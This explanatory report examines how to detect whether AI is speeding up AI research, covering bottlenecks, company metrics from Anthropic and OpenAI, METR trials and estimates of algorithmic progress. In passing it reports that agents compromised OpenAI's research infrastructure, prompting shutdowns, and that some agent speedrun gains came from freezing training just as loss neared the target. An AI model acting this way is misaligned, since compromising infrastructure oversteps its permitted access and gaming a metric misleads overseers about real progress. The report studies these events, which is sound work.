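Below that threshold, AI can still help, but perhaps not noticeably. Burtsev simulates a case in which feedback never becomes self-amplifying. AI systems reach an illustrative threshold for human-level ability after 21.4 years instead of 24, an average speedup of only about 12%. His parameters are assumptions, so this is not a forecast, but it illustrates how the offset argument could be right for the next few years and badly wrong after that.

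### Bottlenecks outside coding

Faster coding helps less if researchers are waiting for something else, such as compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If AI capability and experimental compute work only in combination, better AI systems will soon run out of experiments to perform. Nobody knows how strong this limit is. Whitfill and Wu, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, tried to estimate how far labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

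Much depends on whether researchers can learn from small experiments what will work at large scale. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software progress alone can't produce an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need, and that AI researchers could design experiments better and stop them sooner. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Eth and Davidson still lower their estimate of the returns to research because of the problem, from roughly 1–4 to roughly 0.5–2 when the supply of chips is fixed. The lower range includes values above and below 1, so it supports neither side.

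Human judgement is the other common candidate for the bottleneck. AI systems might write and run experiments well but remain poor at choosing which ones are worth running. Progress would then depend on how quickly people can make those choices, much as in the earlier example, where tripling coding speed made research only 1.29 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may help with some kinds of algorithm far more than with others, and they expect this to cause temporary "growth spurts". For example, if a training process has two necessary steps that each use 50 units of compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain. Improving the same step further can never bring the overall gain to twofold. Limited room for improvement has a similar effect, since code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can improve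 only twofold. In either case, the public trend would rise steeply for a time and then return to its old slope, unless AI also began to help with the step it had not improved.

They also consider a case in which the acceleration is real but narrow. AI systems could quickly get better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving as much at less well-defined work. An index built from a broad mix of tasks would then understate the change, while one dominated by programming and mathematics would show it.

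Bottlenecks are a weaker argument against ever seeing a speedup than they first appear. In Redwood Research's calculation, which already allows for limited compute, a fourfold speedup of staff still made algorithmic progress 2.15 times as fast. Bottlenecks of that strength make the bend in the trend smaller and harder to detect, but they don't remove it. The bend would disappear only if progress depended almost entirely on an input that AI can't supply or replace.

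### Why new data may not end the dispute

Participants in CSET's workshop disagreed about where automation was heading, which Toner and colleagues trace to four different views of how research works.

- **Explosion.** AI systems take over a growing share of research. The productivity boost starts at perhaps 20%, then reaches 10x, 100x and 1,000x as each bottleneck gives way.
- **Fizzle.** Automation spreads in the same way, but the results are too meagre to drive further improvement, and capabilities level off early.
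- **Amdahl's law.** This is a rule from computing: speeding up one part of a system helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. AI systems automate coding and experiments, for example, while people still set the direction.
- **Expanding pie.** People keep discovering that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI systems can't yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central.

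All four can begin with a similar modest boost. If a 20% boost in research productivity carried over fully to the ECI, it would add less than three points to the current growth of fourteen points a year, which is smaller than the margin of error on Claude Fable 5's score alone.

Toner and colleagues also found that both the people who expected rapid progress and the people who expected a plateau could explain away contrary evidence. At the time, AI models had trouble operating a mouse and keyboard. Some participants saw this as a sign that the models lacked general intelligence, while others could blame poor software tools and predict a quick recovery once the tools improved. A rising share of automated tasks could mean that the remaining tasks would soon follow, or that AI had automated the easy ones and progress was about to stall. If nobody has yet run into a bottleneck, it may not exist,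 or it may not have started to matter. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion, or to rule one out, in advance.

The disagreement at the workshop was mostly about the future, and public trends are a poor guide to that because the data could look similar for several years under all four pictures. Whether progress has already sped up is a narrower question. If several independent measures showed a clear and lasting acceleration, both camps could accept it and still disagree about its cause and how long it would continue.

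## The view that the evidence must come from inside AI companies

Public trends can show a speedup without showing its cause, so some people conclude that only records from the companies doing the research can establish the cause. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks reveal a lot about what AI systems can do, but that showing how much those systems speed up AI development takes "direct evidence from within AI companies".

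### What only the companies can see

AI help shows up first in a company's own records. If a coding agent saves a researcher an afternoon, the company can log the saved time the same day. In the earlier example, which used guessed durations, an idea from January reached public scores in August, so insiders would have a lead of about seven months.

Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. An outsider following the ECI would have seen no sign of this change, because at 14 points a year the frontier gains seven points in six months however the companies use their research compute.

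Company records also show how many people a company hired, how much compute they had and how much work it gave to AI systems, all of which the public efficiency series leaves out. In the invented field where AI labour made up for slower hiring, efficiency tripled every year, just as it would have with faster hiring and no AI. A company can use its records to tell these two cases apart.

The same records are relevant to the dispute over bottlenecks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code. No benchmark could have revealed this, and it matters for the pace of research because code can't contribute to the next model until it has been reviewed.

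### Metrics that bear on pace

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that companies could track. Most of the team work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Several of the metrics concern human oversight of AI systems, and the six below are the most relevant to the speed of research. The paper doesn't give a timetable for each metric, so the timings in the table are inferences from the order in which research happens.

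| Metric | What to look for | When it would move | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' use of time | Less coding, more directing and checking of AI systems | As soon as working habits change | New company priorities |
| Staff surveys | Larger reported speedups | At the next survey | Novelty, changed expectations |
| Compute by use | More compute for internal AI use, relative to serving customers | Once staff run agents at scale | Cheaper models, customer demand |
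| Capital share of research spending | Compute costs growing faster than other costs | When budgets change | Bigger training runs, chip prices |
| Headcount and performance | Fewer researchers, or wider gaps between them | Late, possibly after a rise in hiring | Funding, the labour market |
| Compute efficiency | The same result for less compute | Once new methods work | Better data, larger scale |

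To measure how researchers use their time, a company would install software that classifies what is on their screens. The company would then report the mean and median share of time spent on each activity, such as writing code, designing experiments, prompting AI systems or reviewing their output. The earlier worked example used an invented share for coding, which these records would replace with a measured one. The software would miss time spent thinking away from the computer, though, and time shares don't measure effort, since an hour of reviewing AI output may be more tiring than an hour of coding.

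The capital share is compute spending divided by all research and development spending, including wages. It should rise if AI systems take over work from people. Chan and colleagues consider it easy to calculate, because companies already keep the accounts, but it is hard to interpret. A company that spends $60 million on research compute and $40 million on other research and development has a capital share of 60%. If it spends another $20 million on compute, the share rises to 67%, whether the money goes to running coding agents or to a larger training run. Only a breakdown of compute by use would distinguish the two cases.

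Headcount could even rise at a company that is automating quickly, because AI help can make each researcher more valuable as long as some tasks still need people. Compute efficiency is the only one of the six that measures progress directly. Companies are better placed than outsiders to calculate it because they know how much compute they used, but a full estimate may still require training extra models that they have no other use for.

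Chan and colleagues concede that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, which record automation that has already happened. Internal evidence can still come early, because a change in how researchers spend their time follows the tool that caused it but can precede the effect on public scores by months. Tests of AI systems on research tasks would give more warning, but nobody can reliably convert the results into an estimate of research speed.

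A more serious concession is that progress may respond very unevenly to automation. Suppose automated work takes no time and the rest takes as long as before. Automating half of research then doubles its speed. Raising the automated share from 90% to 95% also doubles it, from ten times the original speed to twenty. A company could therefore report extensive automation with little effect on its pace, then a small further increase with a very large one. Chan and colleagues give the example of a single human task, such as setting the direction of research, that holds back everything else until AI systems can do it.

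### What economists would ask for

Cunningham and colleagues show why the missing data matter. Under their condition, research accelerates without any growth in staff or compute if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. Two of these have at least rough public estimates. They set the returns to research at 1, and they estimate from the relationship between training compute and ECI scores that a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points. The missing number is how much each additional ECI point raises research effort, and it would have to be about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

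Almost nothing is known about this last number. As a rough check, Cunningham and colleagues note that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, estimates of uplift were not clearly above zero. If uplift then rose to the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point was ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. That is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think 4x is very likely an overestimate.

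But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. A fourfold gain is two doublings, and if the second came within the last four points, the recent gain was ln 2 / 4, or about 17% a point, slightly above the threshold. Nobody can tell from a single survey whether this happened, but asking the same question after every new model would show when the gains occurred.

They ask companies for data to fill gaps like this one. They consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how research spending divides among people, data, experiments and running AI models, and how much AI systems contribute to research, for example their share of technical advances. To estimate efficiency, they would need the training compute of models released since 2024, for which public estimates are uncertain. They would also like staff numbers by seniority and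 role (researcher or engineer), and annual research spending with a price index made for the purpose. Ordinary price indices don't fit because compute gets cheaper quickly while wages don't. These figures would be used in the growth accounting that tries to separate AI's contribution from that of other inputs.

Some of the requests are for experiments. For example, a company could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute to find out how much a shortage of compute limits research. That would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would cost almost nothing, but it would measure only what managers believe.

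### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic has set itself the most explicit test of the pace of AI progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safety measures to its models' abilities, has a threshold based on achieving two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year. The doubling must also be sustained and attributable to AI.

The attribution requirement makes internal evidence necessary. Since the break in 2024, the field's pace may already be close to double what it was before, whatever the cause. To decide whether AI systems caused a doubling, Anthropic has to judge how fast its researchers would have progressed without them.

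Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, use several kinds of evidence. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked staff whether the model could completely replace a junior researcher. The card for Claude Mythos Preview included the 4x survey result and a long discussion of the model's strengths and weaknesses in research. Recent cards also compare models with people. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. All of this evidence is about how useful or capable a model is, so inferring the pace of progress from it takes judgement.

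According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic judged in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not believe it had doubled the pace. The Mythos 5.1 card a month later also reported no sustained doubling. These findings place the speedup so far between 1x and 2x, but readers can't reconstruct them from the published numbers.

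In September 2026, Anthropic added an R&D Automation Index, which rates research and development tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works alone). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the ratings come from internal work records, including Slack messages. The 26% mentioned earlier is the share of tasks that had reached AL4 by August. More than 90% had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

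The index measures who does the work, and the same score is compatible with very different research speeds. The following estimates assume that its percentages are shares of working time. If the AL4 work took people no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast, well short of Anthropic's threshold. If, in addition, the AL3 work (roughly another 64%) took half as long, research would go about 2.4 times as fast, which is past the threshold.

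Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the lack of standard methods and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. A constant bias in the ratings would have little effect on the trend. But if Anthropic changes the model that does the rating, or if staff start to document their use of AI more thoroughly, the index could rise without any change in the work. Re-rating a fixed sample of old records with each new model would show whether the change of model had affected the ratings.

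Two other results from Anthropic look closer to research. Tom's Hardware describes a test in which each new model has to make the same training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Using the same task each time makes the models comparable, but AI systems are likely to improve fastest on tasks like this one that can be scored automatically.

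In the other test, which concerns judgement, models chose a better next research step than the human researcher in 64% of 129 cases. Anthropic had picked these cases because the human's choice left room for improvement, so the result is not evidence that models choose better in general. Tom's Hardware also points out that Anthropic does not break down how much recent progress came from AI help and how much from compute, data and human research. The share of merged code that Claude writes is an even worse measure of the pace of progress.

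### What OpenAI publishes

OpenAI's most detailed account is *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026. By mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of an AI agent's running time) for every workday of human labour. The ratio had been below 1 until June. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

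The 3.1 agent-workdays are only about 25 hours of running time, or one agent running day and night for each person at work, so the ratio does not mean a fourfold workforce. An hour an agent spends on a bad idea counts as much as an hour spent fixing a serious bug. "Researcher" also covers everyone in the research organisation, including project managers and people who build infrastructure.

OpenAI also tracks the number of experiments per active experimenter, which rose through 2026 and in August was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. This measure is closer to research output, and it rose along with the use of coding agents. But OpenAI notes that its available compute also grew significantly. With twice the compute, researchers could run twice as many experiments of the same size without any help from AI. Experiments per unit of compute, grouped by experiment size, would be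 more informative, although a rise could still reflect better planning by people.

Success on real tasks is a more useful measure than running time. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention. The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and these may well include much of the open-ended work where AI help matters most and is hardest to assess.

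Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. This fits the idea that people still set the direction, but it isn't strong evidence, since an important decision can take one sentence and a routine script hundreds of lines.

Requests for technical help at OpenAI may be more convincing evidence than more obvious measures, because nobody asked for help, or refrained from asking, to influence a report on automation. Researchers posted fewer requests in one of the main channels where other teams answer them, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the difference. One team stopped holding its help sessions altogether. The data suggest that one obstacle to research shrank, but they don't cover others.

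Internal records can also explain a slowdown. After finding on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable model at the time. Over the following week, the computing hardware allocated to Astra-class models in these workloads fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed hardware. Without the company's records, an outsider who saw a longer gap between releases might think that research had slowed and not know that most of this hardware had moved to other models.

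OpenAI says its findings are consistent with a widespread impression among its staff that agents are meaningfully accelerating research. It doesn't estimate by how much, and it expects overall progress to rise more slowly than the measures of activity.

### When people misjudge their own speed

Such impressions have been wrong before. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

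The result is weak evidence about today's tools, which are far better, and developers who know a large project very well may have had the least to gain. The more lasting lesson is that the developers misjudged their own speed. They thought tasks took 80% of the normal time with AI, but the tasks took 119%, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

An error of that size could change the conclusion about whether Anthropic's threshold has been crossed. If the true uplift were about 2.7 (4 / 1.5) instead of 4, Redwood Research's formula would give a speedup in algorithmic progress of about 1.7 times instead of 2.15. Anthropic's staff in 2026 may not make exactly the same error, and experienced users may judge better. But a survey can't show whether the company's progress has doubled in speed unless someone has checked the answers against measured work.

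METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and more developers. In results published in February 2026, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among developers from the original study, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among new recruits the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these estimates unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Time had also become difficult to measure because some developers ran several agents at once. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before.

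The cleanest test of AI help therefore gets harder to run as the help becomes more valuable. A company would face the same problem if it asked its researchers to give up AI for a month, and would also lose a month's progress. Comparing an older model with a newer one, as METR did in its pilot with the training script, avoids much of this. It would measure what a gain in capability is worth to a researcher, the number Cunningham and colleagues lack, though it wouldn't reveal the total effect of AI. AI companies could run such trials on their own research tasks whenever they have a new model.

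### Who checks the figures

Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate their numbers. A large speedup may impress investors and recruits, but Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Companies also define their thresholds differently. Anthropic's concerns the pace of progress, while OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement requires a model to be as useful as giving every researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. A company could therefore reach one threshold while still far from the other.

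Anthropic and OpenAI could realistically adopt common standards, because both already borrow from Epoch AI. Anthropic uses Epoch's scale of automation, and OpenAI uses Epoch's classification of research activities, which range from deciding what to work on to communicating results. If both companies published the level of automation for each activity, outsiders could compare the companies and see which parts of research still depended on people.

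Outside access would help more. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, their work would include monitoring key metrics. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations could also run staff surveys using a common protocol, and that companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps for publication as industry totals. Evaluators could check whether the ratings match the work, but they would still need experiments to estimate how fast the company would have moved without AI.

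Public data are a useful check on what companies report. If a company claimed that AI had doubled its overall rate of progress, but its released models were still improving at the old rate two years later, either the claim was wrong or the company was holding its models back for longer and longer. The view that the evidence must come from inside is therefore too strong, although company records can reveal a speedup earlier and provide much more information about its cause.

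## How precisely algorithmic progress can be measured

Researchers infer algorithmic progress by measuring how much models have improved, estimating how much of the improvement came from extra training compute, and crediting the rest to better methods and data. Economists calculate productivity growth similarly, as the output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Any error in the compute figures, or in the assumed effect of compute, therefore ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI has collected estimates for pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns to predict text. Including error bars, these estimates range from 1.1x to 300x a year.

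### From text prediction to a capability index

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known early figure. It estimates that, among models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The halving time is equivalent to a 2.8x reduction in compute each year, usually rounded to 3x, with an interval of about 1.8x to 5.3x.

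The interval covers only the errors that the statistical model allows for. Ho has since acknowledged in Epoch AI's newsletter that a model in which efficiency depends only on the date treats all companies as equally efficient at any one time, which they clearly are not. Parker Whitfill, a researcher at METR, has argued that this could bias such estimates greatly in either direction, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower.

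In December 2025, Ho and colleagues replaced loss with the capability scale they had built from benchmark scores. They assumed that

C = k · log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and log is the natural logarithm. The parameter k is the capability gained from each unit of log compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. At their average k of 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, or about nine ECI points. Among the leading models b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply compute by

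exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9,

so the central estimate is about 6x a year.

The result depends heavily on k. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that a developer trained with the same methods and data, because otherwise the effects of better methods get mixed up with those of extra compute. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. The last row of the table gives the result of fitting k to every model with a compute figure, regardless of family.

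| Source of k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x (2x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x (1x to 10x) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x (7x to 50x) |
| All models with compute figures | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7x (1.1x to 6.5x) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If compute does little for capability, better methods must account for more of the observed gain, so b rises faster. Each unit of b also corresponds to more compute. A modest drop in k, from 0.20 to 0.12, therefore raises the central figure from 4x to 20x. Estimates across the families range from 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the central figure would be between 4x and 5x.

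The estimate from all models has a narrower interval but isn't more trustworthy. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so fitting a line to all of them mixes some of the effect of better methods into the effect of compute. That makes k too high and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. A regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20x a year, with an interval of 7x to 40x, but it doesn't separate the two causes well for the same reason.

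### Efficiency at which scale, and of what

Part of the disagreement would remain even with perfect data, because the estimates measure different things.

The equation with a constant k assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training models with old and new designs. According to Epoch AI, most of the efficiency gain came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, and better balancing model size against the amount of training data. The total gain exceeds 20,000-fold when extrapolated to a training run of 10^23 operations. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as efficiency gains of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x a year at frontier scale.

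The extrapolation is bold, since none of the experiments used more than 10^18 operations. Within the measured range, the Transformer's advantage grew roughly in proportion to compute^0.42. If that trend continued, a developer whose training compute grew 4.5x a year would record an efficiency gain of about 1.9x a year over the older design, all of it from an invention made in 2017.

A slowdown in compute growth could therefore look like a slowdown in research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that researchers may have favoured methods that help most at large scale because they expected to have more compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for different methods.

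Estimates also differ in whether they measure progress at the frontier or the fall in compute needed to catch up with it. To measure catch-up, researchers find the first model to reach a given capability level, then look for later models that reached it with less compute. Ho and colleagues tried this for ten overlapping bands of capability and got estimates from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x. The Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16x to 60x a year in December 2025.

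Catching up is probably easier than advancing the frontier because a follower can learn from an existing model. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to copy. Catch-up rates are therefore useful for predicting when a dangerous capability will become cheap, but they are little help in predicting how fast the best models will improve.

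Differences between companies can also be mistaken for algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that fivefold difference as one month of progress would imply an annual efficiency gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

The 3x figure covers only pretraining, while much recent improvement has come from post-training. In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Ho gave a best guess of about 10x a year for the whole training process, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, though he adds that his numbers might be different on another day. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Whitfill and others' estimate of 3.5x for the whole process. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend.

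Ho himself finds 10x a year hard to reconcile with how models are built. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate their compute efficiency would differ about a million-fold, yet their designs look rather similar. He thinks better data and larger training runs explain much of the difference.

### Timed contests

The NanoGPT speedrun avoids several of these problems by fixing the goal. Contestants train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on eight H100 chips until its loss on a fixed collection of web text falls to 3.28. They publish their code, and their result is the measured training time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut that time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup (METR, 2026).

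Comparing today's records with the original training of GPT-2 in 2019 gives a longer series. Whitfill estimates that the training time needed on fixed hardware has fallen by a factor of about 700, or 2.5x a year over seven years. But that includes gains from running the chips more efficiently, while algorithmic efficiency is defined here by the number of operations needed. By that definition, the improvement over the same period is only 1.6x to 1.7x a year.

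| Progress on GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training time on fixed hardware | about 700x | 2.5x |
| Training cost in dollars | about 600x | 2.5x |
| Operations, with better use of data | about 300x | 2.2x |
| Operations, with data held fixed | about 30x | 1.6x |

The cost figure comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on the original model, and Karpathy can now beat its test results for about $73, a reduction of about 600x. This is close to the 700x figure only by coincidence, because it includes savings from cheaper hardware. Gundlach estimates in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* that the price of an operation fell about tenfold from 2019 to 2024. Dividing the reduction by ten leaves a gain of about 60x, or 1.8x a year.

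Gundlach also made both estimates based on operations. The one that includes data is less certain because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how long it trained GPT-2 on its data. Even with data left out, his methods give different results. For 2019 to 2023, the speedrun trend implies a 6.8-fold gain in efficiency, while his laboratory experiments predict a 2.85-fold gain at the same scale. He suspects that some speedrun tricks don't carry over to larger models and that the experiments missed some innovations.

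The measured rate also depends on the dates chosen. The speedup was about 6.5x a year over the whole contest, but only about 2x from January 2025 to April 2026. METR found that the first 20 records mostly imported or adapted known techniques, and later contestants had fewer of those left to add.

The contest omits much of what matters at an AI company. It has no post-training, it doesn't allow better data, and its models are tiny. Some of its inventions have spread. For example, the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted Muon, an optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model's numbers during training). Other inventions help only at this size.

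Counting operations also misses some engineering progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers have to work hard just to keep faster chips and larger clusters busy. If they succeed, outsiders see a company training bigger models at the same level of chip use, so they record compute growth but no algorithmic progress. The efficiency series would therefore miss any AI help with this engineering.

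The amount of human effort also varies. In a July study, METR (2026) estimated very roughly that contestants had spent 1,650 hours on all the records up to April 2026, less than one person's full-time work for a year. Ten of the 38 contributors accounted for 90% of the speedup. A few new enthusiasts could therefore double the pace without help from AI.

METR did find a surprisingly regular pattern, in which each further 1% speedup took about 16 hours of work as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In the model from the offset argument, this corresponds to a β of about 0, meaning that ideas did not get noticeably harder to find. If that were true of AI research in general, AI help would not have to make up for harder problems, and a lasting increase in research effort would produce a lasting increase in pace. METR doubts that the pattern holds over a wider range, and its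 estimates of hours are too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

### Records by AI agents

By April 2026, four speedrun records credited an AI agent alongside a person. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had not been applying a setting for months. METR classed none of the four contributions as deep, but recent human records were not much different. The official history doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much they cost or how closely people directed the agents.

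METR's July study provides some of that information. METR ran six models as autonomous agents starting from record 78, spending up to $10,000 on each run. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no gains that held up when METR remeasured their solutions. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. METR estimates that a 1% gain takes roughly $2,500 of human labour, so people could have made the same improvements for less than $4,000. It estimates that the whole contest took $250,000 of labour.

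METR summarises such results with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and human researchers achieve the same improvement. Opus 4.8's was $3,300. That number depends heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. It drops to $120 if the assumed cost is $1,000 per 1% improvement, and rises to $14,400 if it is $10,000. The contest's maintainer judged that only 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth merging. Some of the rest depended on stopping or freezing parts of the training just as the loss approached the target.

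Newer agents are probably better than those METR tested. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that the test left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, covers 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on another track of the contest, where only the optimizer may change. By its measure, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of a performance gap and Opus 4.8 closed 39.4%. Prime Intellect's account of autonomous speedrunning reports that agents were very good at tuning settings and combining methods, but struggled to come up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving.

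The list of official records understates AI help, because counting the records that credit an agent misses cases where people used AI to come up with ideas. For example, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes a team whose May 2026 record drew on ideas from recent papers and from research sessions with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

### An uncertain level and a detectable change

None of this uncertainty about the level rules out detecting a change. A bathroom scale that reads 10% too high still shows correctly that someone's weight has doubled. An error in k works partly like that. If capability rises by ΔC a year and log compute by g, the equation of Ho and colleagues gives

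rate of algorithmic progress = Δb / k = (ΔC − k · g) / k.

The ratio of a later rate to an earlier one is

(ΔC₂ − k · g₂) / (ΔC₁ − k · g₁).

The division by k, which caused much of the difference between 4x and 20x, cancels out. Compute growth still has to be subtracted, and that step still involves k.

The same cancellation makes Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration (15% more research effort per ECI point) less sensitive to its inputs than it appears. They assumed algorithmic progress of 3x a year and a gain of 6.5 ECI points per unit of log compute. The December 2025 estimates of 6x and about 4 points also give about 15%, because the faster progress offsets the smaller effect of compute.

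Subtracting compute's contribution greatly changes the acceleration measured at the April 2024 bend. If training compute grew 4.5x a year throughout, in line with the long-run trend of 4x to 5x that Cunningham and colleagues cite, then with k at 0.168 it contributed 0.25 units a year both before and after the bend. Better methods and data would account for the other 0.10 of the 0.352 units gained per year before the bend and 0.44 of the 0.689 after it, so algorithmic progress would have become about 4.4 times as fast. The ratio is 3.0 with k at 0.12 and 7.6 with k at 0.20.

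The size of the acceleration is therefore very uncertain, but its direction isn't. Compute could explain the whole bend only if its growth had jumped from 4.5x a year to about 33x at the average k, or to 24x at the highest of the three family estimates. But according to Epoch AI, training compute didn't grow much in the year to early 2026, while capabilities kept improving. This reasoning assumes that k stayed the same. If reasoning models gain more from each unit of compute than older models did, k rose at the bend and no longer cancels.

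A smaller change would be much easier to miss. On the same assumptions, about 6 of the 14 ECI points that the frontier now gains each year come from compute and 8 from algorithmic progress. In the first worked example, AI help with coding made research 1.29 times as fast, which would add 2.3 points a year. If compute growth slowed from 4.5x to 2.5x a year at the same time, that would subtract 2.4 points from the yearly gain, leaving it almost unchanged. If compute growth instead rose from 4.5x to 8x a year, the yearly gain would increase by the same 2.3 points without any AI help.

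To tell these cases apart, we need to know how fast training compute is growing, but Cunningham and colleagues describe data on it since 2024 as scarce. If outsiders overestimated every model's compute threefold, their estimates of growth from one model to the next would still be correct. An error that changes over time would distort those estimates. Suppose that the part of training missing from public estimates, such as post-training and the generation of artificial training data, grows from 10% to 50% of total training compute within a year. The estimates would then understate that year's compute growth by a factor of 1.8 and overstate algorithmic progress by the same factor, so true progress of 4x would look like 7.2x.

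Companies could fix much of this without revealing how much compute they use. They would only need to publish each released model's training compute as a multiple of its predecessor's, and to count every stage of training the same way each time.

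## How long a change of trend takes to become statistically clear

Even with exact compute figures, each new model would land somewhat above or below the trend. A steeper trend becomes clear only once the extra progress exceeds that scatter. School mathematics is enough to estimate how long this takes.

### The waiting time

Suppose an observer knows the old trend exactly and knows the date on which progress may have sped up. If the new slope is steeper by δ per year, a model released t years after that date should score δ · t above the old trend line. Each model's measured score differs from its expected score by a random error with standard deviation σ. Suppose also that m such models are released each year.

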